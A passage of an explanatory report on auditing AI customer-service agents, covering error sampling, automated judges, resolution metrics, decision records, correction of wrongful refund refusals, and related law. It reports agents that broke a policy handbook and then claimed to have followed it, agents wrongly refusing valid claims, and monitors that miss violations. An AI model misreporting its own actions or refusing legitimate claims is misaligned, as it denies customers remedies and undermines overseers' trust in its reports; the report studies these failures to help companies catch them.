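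The reviewers found 42 errors in the 600 cases they checked, while a purely random sample of that size would have contained about 11. The sample's 7% error rate greatly overstates the overall rate, because risky cases make up a much larger share of the sample than of all decisions. To correct for this, the company multiplies the errors found in each group by the number of cases that each reviewed case represents, then adds the results. That gives an estimated 190 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 1.9%.

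The corrected estimate is less certain than it looks because nearly half of it comes from two errors. Finding one more error among the ordinary cases would raise it to 2.35%. If the company reviewed no ordinary cases, weighting could not account for the errors among them, so the company should always review some cases chosen at random.

### Spending a limited review budget

To show reviewers the most likely errors first, a company needs a way to rank cases. Wang (2026) tested such ranking in *Confidently Wrong*, using questions about company accounts, such as calculating a percentage change from a table. Three small models (8 to 9 billion parameters) each answered about 6,100 questions and got 30% to 40% of them wrong.

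One ranking used the model's own judgement of whether its answer was correct. Another used a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it writes the answer. The table gives the share of wrong answers that reviewers would catch, assuming they recognise every error they see.

| Share of answers reviewed | Model | Ranked by the model's own judgement | Ranked by the probe |
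|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen3-8B | 22% | 27% |
| 20% | Qwen3-8B | 37% | 45% |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 58% |
| 20% | Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% |
| 20% | Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 44% |

Reviewing a random 20% of answers would catch 20% of the errors, so either ranking is much better than none. But even the best ranking left more than half of the errors outside the 20% selected for review.

The hardest errors to catch were those the model made consistently. Wang had each model answer each question eight more times. Depending on the model, 5% to 19% of all answers were wrong even though all eight repeats agreed with them. Deciding a case twice and comparing the results would not have exposed these errors. With a 20% budget, the model's own judgement caught 7% to 23% of them, compared with 26% to 40% for the probe.

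These were financial questions with numerical answers, not support tickets. The probe also worked poorly when Wang trained it on one set of financial questions and tested it on another. It needs access to the model's internals, which a company doesn't have if it rents a model from a provider. A company can still use the same test to compare its own rankings, by taking old cases with known errors and counting how many of them each ranking would have put before a reviewer. The rankings might be based on contradictory records, blocked tool calls or skipped checks of the kind that produces near misses.

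### Automated judges

An automated judge is a language model that reads transcripts and marks errors. It can read every conversation, which is impractical for human reviewers. Whether it can replace them depends on which errors it misses, and many evaluations don't measure that.

In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), automated judges examined each step that two AI agents took in the *τ-bench* shop tasks. Three experienced data scientists then checked the flagged steps and labelled each flag as right, right about the location but wrong about the reason, or a false alarm.

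| Judge | Flags | Right | Right location, poor reason | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 375 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 425 | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 204 | 63% | 26% | 11% |

Across these tasks and a set of coding tasks, Pisupati and colleagues found that the strongest judge's agreement with people was about 88% on location and 65% on reasoning. A company could reasonably use such a judge to point out suspicious steps, but shouldn't rewrite its policy or prompt based only on the judge's explanation. The judges were also told to flag inefficient steps, so a correct flag may mark a needless lookup rather than a broken rule.

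The data scientists never read conversations that no judge had flagged, so the number of errors that all the judges missed is unknown. In the shop tasks, Qwen3 flagged 182 real errors and GPT-OSS with high reasoning flagged 314, so Qwen3 must have missed at least 132. The judge with the fewest false alarms also reported the fewest errors. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

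Zhang, Wang and Lei measured how many errors an automated quality check missed. In 100 test conversations with the coffee-ordering agent, people confirmed 23 defects, but the check marked none of the conversations as failed. In an earlier batch, it caught two of nine recurring problems.

However, the model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the basket or the customer's confirmation of the order. The scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so the model filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Those scores didn't affect the final pass-or-fail result anyway. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

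A company can fix that by adding categories for policy, required steps and false statements, and by having a person review serious flags. Errors that span several messages are harder to catch. One customer asked for the total, asked two questions about caffeine, then wrote "just confirm my order". A judge that scores only the latest reply can't tell whether the agent confirmed the right thing.

AI judges do best on narrow questions that can be answered from the record. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports a test in which a judge answered three yes-or-no questions about summaries of 522 support cases, such as whether the summary was true to the conversation. The judge agreed with an expert auditor more closely than ordinary annotators did on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times faster.

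How well a judge agrees with a person can vary greatly within one study. *The Harness Is the Model* compared two judges with a person on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judges scored 0.81 and 0.92 on whether the agent had falsely denied taking an action, but neither scored above 0.09 on whether a status message was misleading.

A judge can agree with an expert on most replies and still miss violations. In *CompliBench* (2026), a judge agreed with an expert on 95 of 100 airline replies. But the software had already rewritten replies until the judge accepted them, so the five disagreements are probably violations that the judge missed. Another judge was right on 84% of replies altered to break a rule.

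An automated judge can select decisions for people to review, provided people also read some of the decisions it passes. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 10,000 decisions and reviewers confirm 120 errors. They also read 600 of the 9,700 decisions it passed and find three errors. At that rate, the judge probably missed about 49 errors and caught about 71% of the total.

The estimate rests on only three errors, so the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 92%. Without the second sample, the company would know only about the 120. Zhang and colleagues point out that a standard correction for an imperfect detector doesn't help when the detector flags nothing, because there is no number to correct.

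### Outcome measures that mislead

Companies often judge an AI agent by the share of conversations that end without a human employee stepping in. This measure counts customers who gave up along with those whose problem the agent solved. Other measures help, but most can also look good for reasons other than good service.

| Measure | What can make it look too good |
|---|---|
| Conversations that end without a person | Customers give up |
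| Recontact rate | Customers give up, or return through a channel that the company doesn't match |
| Complaints | Complaining is difficult, or customers believe the wrong answer |
| Reversals | Few customers appeal, or the person who hears the appeal sees only a summary |
| Wrongful refusals in a random sample | Reviewers miss errors |

Only a review of randomly chosen refusals includes customers who don't complain. Suppose the AI agent refuses 1,000 claims, 60 customers complain, and a human representative reverses 45 of the refusals. That is 75% of the refusals that drew complaints and 4.5% of all refusals, but neither figure is the rate of wrongful refusals. If reviewers then read 200 random refusals and find that 20 were wrong, the company can estimate that about 100 of the 1,000 were wrong, more than twice the 45 reversed after complaints.

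Reversals and complaints are still useful because they arrive quickly and point to particular rules. But a fall in either is hard to interpret, since the AI agent may have improved or the complaints form may have become harder to find.

### Paying per resolved conversation

Some vendors charge for each conversation that the AI agent resolves, so the definition of "resolved" affects the bill as well as the statistics. Intercom, which sells an AI agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. According to Fin's pricing page, businesses pay $0.99 per resolution, and 24 hours of silence after Fin's last reply counts as an "assumed resolution", even if the customer left in frustration.

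Fin removes the charge for a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. It doesn't charge when the customer asks for a person, or when it detects frustration and hands over the case. But a conversation still counts as resolved if a human representative joins after Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help. A case could therefore count as resolved even though a reviewer stepped in to correct a wrongful refusal.

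Suppose the AI agent finishes 700 of 1,000 conversations without human staff and solves the customer's problem in 500. Of the other 200 customers, 50 come back to the same conversation, 30 phone instead, and 120 give up. The company would report that 70% of conversations ended without human staff, although the agent solved only 50%. Under Fin's published terms, the company would apparently pay for 650 resolutions. That comes to about $644 before any monthly fee, or $1.29 for each problem the agent solved.

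This pricing has an advantage over charging per message, because the vendor earns nothing from a customer who has to ask for a person. But when a customer accepts a wrong refusal, the vendor collects its fee, the company keeps the $80, and neither has a financial reason to look for the mistake. A company can reduce this problem by agreeing with the vendor that a resolution doesn't count if the customer returns through any channel within a set period, or if a reviewer finds the decision was wrong.

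## Keeping records, correcting errors and answering for them

When a reviewer finds that the AI agent wrongly refused the headphones claim, the company has to work out how it happened, pay the customer and look for other customers the agent treated the same way. How much of this the company can do depends on what it recorded at the time.

### What makes a decision reviewable

A decision is reviewable if someone who wasn't involved can establish what information the AI agent had, which version of which rule applied, who or what had authority to decide, what the company did, and how to undo it. A decision record is the set of stored facts that makes this possible.

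The table shows two completed records for the headphones case. In the first, the AI agent asks about the fault and pays. In the second, it takes "no good any more" to mean that the customer has changed their mind.

| Field | Refund paid | Claim wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | D-2071, May 5, 10:42 | D-2071, May 5, 10:40 |
| Customer's words | "No good any more", then "the left side is dead" | "No good any more" |
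| Facts from company records | Identity confirmed; $80; delivered April 1; no refunds in 90 days | The same |
| Facts from the customer alone | The left side has stopped working | None, because the AI agent didn't ask |
| Rule and version | Fault claims, 12 months; returns handbook, version 4 | Change of mind, 30 days; returns handbook, version 4 |
| Authority | AI agent, up to $100 | A person must approve refusal of a possible fault claim |
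| Software in use | Versions of the model, prompt and guard | The same |
| Checks | Identity passed; amount within both limits | Identity passed; no approval on file |
| Action | $80 to the original card, with payment reference | Case closed as refused |
| Message to the customer | Refund confirmed | "The 30-day limit has passed" |
| How to undo it | Ask the customer to repay | Reopen the case and pay $80 |
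| Who can reverse it | Returns manager | Returns manager |

With the second record, a reviewer can find the mistake in a minute. The AI agent never asked whether the headphones worked, and nobody approved the refusal.

The record should contain the values the AI agent used as well as links to them. If the courier corrects the delivery date in June, a link to the order will show the new date, and a reviewer may blame the agent for a decision that was right on the facts it had in May. The policy can also change, so the company needs to keep every old version.

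### Why a transcript or an explanation is not enough

A transcript of what the customer and the AI agent wrote to each other doesn't show whether the promised refund went out, which version of the handbook was in force, or whether anyone approved the decision. Adding the tool calls to the record shows whether the refund went out, but not the other two.

The AI agent's own explanation is even weaker evidence, as shown by the agents that broke a handbook and then claimed to have followed it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn that the system that acted may also write the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that justify the action. As with the handover note, ordinary software should fill in the record from tool results, and the AI agent should not be able to edit it. The company can also store the explanation, labelled as the AI agent's account,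 because it may help to locate a misreading.

Running the case again can't replace the record either, because results vary between runs. A rerun may help explain what went wrong, but it can't establish what happened on May 5.

### Correcting an error and everything it affected

Suppose the company changed the AI agent's instructions on May 1. On May 20, a reviewer notices that the agent has been refusing fault claims under the change-of-mind rule.

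1. Stop the error. The company withdraws the AI agent's authority to refuse returns after day 30 and sends those cases to people. The AI agent can go on paying claims, since the error doesn't affect them.
2. Find the affected cases. A search of the decision records for refusals under the change-of-mind rule since May 1 returns 400.
3. Sort them. A person reads what each customer wrote. In 250 cases the customer had clearly changed their mind, in 90 the customer reported a fault, and 60 are unclear.
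4. Repay or reopen. The company pays the 90 customers, which costs $7,200 at $80 each, and asks the other 60 whether the item worked.
5. Tell the customers. The message says that the company applied the wrong rule, states what it has paid, and gives a way to dispute the amount.
6. Amend whatever caused the error, which might be the policy, the prompt, a guard or a branch in the workflow graph.
7. Retest, and only then give the AI agent its authority back.

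The search should go back to the day the instructions changed, because the first complaint may have come weeks later. It should also cover customers' messages as well as recorded refusals, since some customers will have left as soon as the AI agent mentioned the 30-day limit, before it recorded a refusal.

Before paying, someone should check whether a customer has since received the refund in another conversation. The company should also date the late refunds from the original request. Otherwise an $80 payment made in June will count towards the customer's 90-day limit for too long and may cause a wrongful handover in August.

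Customers who accepted the wrong answer are owed just as much as those who argued. Paying only those who complain would leave most of the $7,200 with the company.

Mistakes in the customer's favour are harder to reverse. If the AI agent paid 90 refunds, totalling $7,200, that policy didn't allow, the company could ask for the money back, but many customers will have spent it in good faith. It will often be cheaper to write off the money and fix the rule than to try to collect it.

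### Feeding corrections back without causing new errors

When a reviewer marks the headphones refusal as wrong, the correction gives the right answer for that case only. The AI agent needs a general rule, and many rules would fit the correction. For example, if the agent followed the rule "Pay when the customer says 'no good any more'", it would decide this case correctly but would also pay someone who simply dislikes the sound.

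Experts at BMO flagged wrong decisions and gave the correct results, but not the general rules behind them. Shu and colleagues' ESCROW system has several copies of a language model analyze separate batches of these failures. By default, it keeps a proposed change to an instruction only if enough copies suggest changing that instruction, so one unusual case is less likely to change the rule for everyone.

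ESCROW's instructions solved 80.0% of 210 new cases. Instructions that a model had converted straight from the policy solved 23.3%, and the same instructions after editing by human experts solved 60.0%. The experts had relied on intuition and hadn't systematically retested their edits, so the comparison is stronger evidence that retesting helps than that people edit instructions badly.

In one run, ESCROW rejected four of nine proposed versions because each made at least one category of case noticeably worse. All four would have passed on overall accuracy and cost alone.

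Old errors can also return. Shu and colleagues updated the instructions after each of four successive 15-day periods of feedback, with 210 cases per period. In one arm, the system kept a record of the cases it had already fixed, showed some of them to the model that rewrote the instructions, and included a sample in each test. In the other arm, it did not keep them.

| | Success on past cases at the start | After four updates |
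|---|---|---|
| Fixed cases forgotten | 85.7% | 70% |
| Fixed cases remembered | 85.7% | about 84% |

This is good evidence for keeping a permanent file of corrected cases, though the experiment can't separate the effect of showing the old cases to the rewriting model from that of retesting them. On new cases, the arm that kept the corrected cases was about three percentage points ahead at the end, which could be chance. All these figures count a case as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. A customer gets one attempt, so the success rate in service would be lower.

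Tablan and colleagues left the instructions alone and stored lessons in a searchable memory instead. Besides the test of Claude Sonnet 5 described earlier, they ran Mistral Large, a weaker model, with two kinds of feedback:

| Feedback to Mistral Large after each task | Average success | Solved tasks that it solved again in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | – |
| Whether the result was right or wrong | 10.3% | 88% |
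| The correct actions, after a failure | 17.0% | 65% |

The model learned more from corrections, but its new successes were less stable. It failed about a third of the tasks it had solved in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 5 did better, at 83%. A company therefore can't assume an error is fixed just because the AI agent got the case right once after the correction.

New lessons could also make the AI agent fail cases it already handled well. Without a memory, Mistral Large solved 13 of the 97 tasks at least once. With corrections, it solved 32, including only 10 of the original 13. Chance could explain the loss of three, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lessons did any harm.

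The feedback in this test was always right, which it won't be in a real company. A reviewer's mistake would carry over to every later case. All three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

Some of its restrictions are still worth copying. The AI agent could save lessons only after a conversation had ended, so a customer couldn't persuade it to store a false rule halfway through. If it failed and wasn't given the correct answer, it could record what to avoid but not what to do.

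Lessons also carried over when the model changed. Mistral Large reached 28.9% using lessons that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected, so a company that switches models may be able to keep its existing lessons.

For refunds, editing the AI agent's instructions is safer than using a memory, because a person can read the change before it takes effect. In the memory experiment, nobody reviewed the lessons. A company that does use a memory should add a field to the decision record listing the lessons the agent retrieved, or a reviewer won't know what influenced the decision.

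### Permitted, logged and without recourse

The correction procedure starts when someone at the company notices an error. If nobody does, the customer has to raise it, and Shi and DiFranzo argue that even systems that keep excellent records may give the customer no way to do so.

On one account, AI agents are appealing because people can stop watching them. Permissions, logs and approval gates take over the checking that people used to do. If the company builds the logs but no way to stop or reverse an action, the customer has to prove an error without being able to see the logs.

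An action can be followed through seven stages: permission, the action itself, the trace, a checkpoint before the consequence, validation, recovery and contestation, in which someone affected can challenge the action and get a review. A failure at any stage leaves the action partly unaccountable, even if every other stage works.

A review of 63 documents examined which stages developers describe in public. Of these documents, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation and governance frameworks.

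| Stage or control | Documents that describe it clearly, of 63 |
|---|---|
| Tools the AI agent can use | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 |
| Timing of checkpoints | 6 |
| Independence of the checker | 4 |
| Recovery | 2 |
| Contestation | 1 |

These counts are weak evidence about real companies. The researchers chose documents with a lot of technical detail, and they accept that the systems may have controls the documents leave out. A research paper on tool use would not normally describe a complaints department, and a company's appeal process is more likely to appear in its terms of service. One person also did the main coding.

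Their example from retail and airline service is also reconstructed from published tests, not taken from an actual incident. The argument therefore depends on whether such a case could plausibly arise, and it could. Suppose the buyer gave the headphones to a friend, and the friend reports the fault. The AI agent sends a code to the buyer's phone, the friend can't supply it, and the agent declines to discuss the order. The agent has followed policy and the log is complete, but the friend still has broken headphones and no order number to use when asking for a review.

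The friend may have no right to a refund, since the contract was with the buyer, but someone should be able to explain this and say that the buyer can claim instead. Shi and DiFranzo would give someone in the friend's position a reference number, the basis for the decision and the name of whoever can review it, without giving access to the rest of the account.

Customers who cannot appeal inside the company can still dispute a card payment, complain to a regulator or go to court, so the argument is too strong if it means they have no recourse. These routes are slow, though, and few people would take them over $80, although one passenger did take an airline to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

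### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within days. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule.

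Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its employees or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal observed that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

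The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The records affected the outcome. Moffatt had the screenshot. Air Canada relied partly on its contract terms but didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, and it provided no information about how the chatbot worked.

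The decision has limited legal reach. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions don't bind courts or other tribunals, even in British Columbia. The chatbot in the case only gave information and couldn't change a booking. A customer with a valid fault claim wouldn't need the same legal argument, because they have a right to a remedy whatever the AI agent wrote.

If the AI agent tells a customer that a return on day 40 is fine, and the customer relies on this and pays for postage, a guard that then blocks the refund enforces the policy, but the company may still be liable. The company needs to check such promises before the agent sends them, or be ready to honour some of them.

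Regulators have since taken the same position on responsibility. As the first section described, the UK's competition authority treats an AI agent much like an employee when deciding whether a business is responsible. On October 1, 2026, three New York City agencies declared that relying on AI doesn't relieve a business of responsibility for breaking the law, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

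### New York City's proposed rule

On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule for automated customer service. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that it would apply to any company doing business in the city whose system handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. According to National Law Review, the rule would cover old-fashioned phone menus and rule-based chatbots.

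The company would have to promptly tell the customer that they are dealing with an automated system. It would also have to offer a transfer to a person in a single step, such as a button or a voice command. The customer wouldn't have to give a reason, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could instead explain how to reach a person another way.

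A company that advertises customer service also couldn't keep sending people to menus that don't address their problem, or answer them with "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information". The wrongful refusal of the headphones claim might count as erroneous information.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) lists the records that companies would have to keep for three years, including a log of every covered interaction, the disclosures made at the start, yearly totals, and evidence of the alternatives offered to customers who wanted a person. The city could use these records to check whether customers reached someone, which is harder under California's AB 1609 because that law requires no record of response times. But an interaction log is mainly a transcript, so a company could keep every item on the list and still be unable to tell which version of its returns policy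 the AI agent applied.

Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones, and the company might also have to compensate customers. How strongly the fines deter companies depends on how the city counts violations. For the 90 wrongly refused customers in the earlier example, fines at the first-violation rate would total $47,250 if the city counted each refusal separately, but only $525 if it counted the faulty instructions as a single violation.

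Private lawsuits may be the larger risk. National Law Review notes that a separate bill would let consumers and some non-profits sue over unlawful practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A breach of the chatbot rule could support such a claim if both measures pass.

Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem, Infobae reports. The question is fair, because counting "resolved" conversations is a poor way to measure solved problems, but the duties to disclose and to transfer don't depend on the answer. The law professor Adam Levitin raises two objections that were also raised against AB 1609: the person the customer reaches may have no authority, and the cost may raise prices. The proposal, as described, addresses the first objection no better than California's law does.

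It's also unclear which companies the rule would cover. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that airlines and national banks fall outside it because they are under federal jurisdiction. If so, it wouldn't help a passenger in Moffatt's position. National Law Review treats whether the rule would cover banks as an open question.

The rule was still a proposal with no effective date when WilmerHale described it on November 26. Sundaram and National Law Review gave November 19 as the date of the public hearing, but Legal 500, writing on October 30, gave December 18 as both the hearing date and the comment deadline. The city may have postponed the hearing.

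### Duties in the European Union

Two EU laws matter most for ordinary support. One is the AI Act. If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50 requires its provider to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from August 2, 2026. An unlabelled email like the one Cursor sent from "Sam" could breach it.

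The Act's heavier duties, such as automatic logging and human oversight, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not software that decides a shop's refunds.

The other law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the customer can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

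This may or may not cover an $80 refusal. The sum is too small to affect most people significantly, but refusing a remedy that the law guarantees could count as a legal effect. Refusing credit or closing an account the customer depends on is much more likely to qualify.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who approves every refusal in one click may not count as the decision-maker. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so a company should check the wording in force.

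Colorado draws a similar line between routine and consequential decisions. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* describes rules, adopted on November 19, that let people correct wrong data behind an adverse decision and ask for human review where commercially reasonable. A company that declines a review must justify its decision with specific evidence. The underlying law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a federal court order is blocking enforcement for now.

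### How long to keep the records

A customer who discovers an error after ten months needs the company to still have the evidence. But support conversations contain addresses, payment details and sometimes medical facts, such as a burned ear, and anything the company stores can leak. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a fuller log can increase surveillance of customers and staff without making it easier for either group to get errors corrected.

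The GDPR requires a company to collect only the personal data it needs and to keep it no longer than necessary, but sets no general time limit. It lets the company keep data it needs for legal claims. In England and Wales, a customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so a company may need to keep some records for years.

The company can avoid much of the conflict by setting different retention periods for different material. It could keep the short decision record for three years and delete the full conversation after six months, unless a dispute has begun. With 10,000 conversations a month, it would hold about 60,000 full conversations at any time instead of 360,000, so a leak would expose a sixth as many.

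When conversations are deleted early, some errors will surface after the text is gone, so the decision record should include the customer's first message in full. If the record contains only the label "change of mind", nobody will be able to tell in month ten that the customer had written "no good any more". New York's rule would not allow early deletion for the interactions it covers, because it requires the logs themselves to be kept for three years.

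Who can see a record matters as much as how long the company keeps it. A human representative answering a complaint needs the decision record, while someone investigating a faulty guard needs the tool calls but usually not the customer's name. The customer needs the decision number, the reason and the name of someone who can reverse the decision. If the company sends these with every refusal, the customer has a copy even if the company later deletes its own records.
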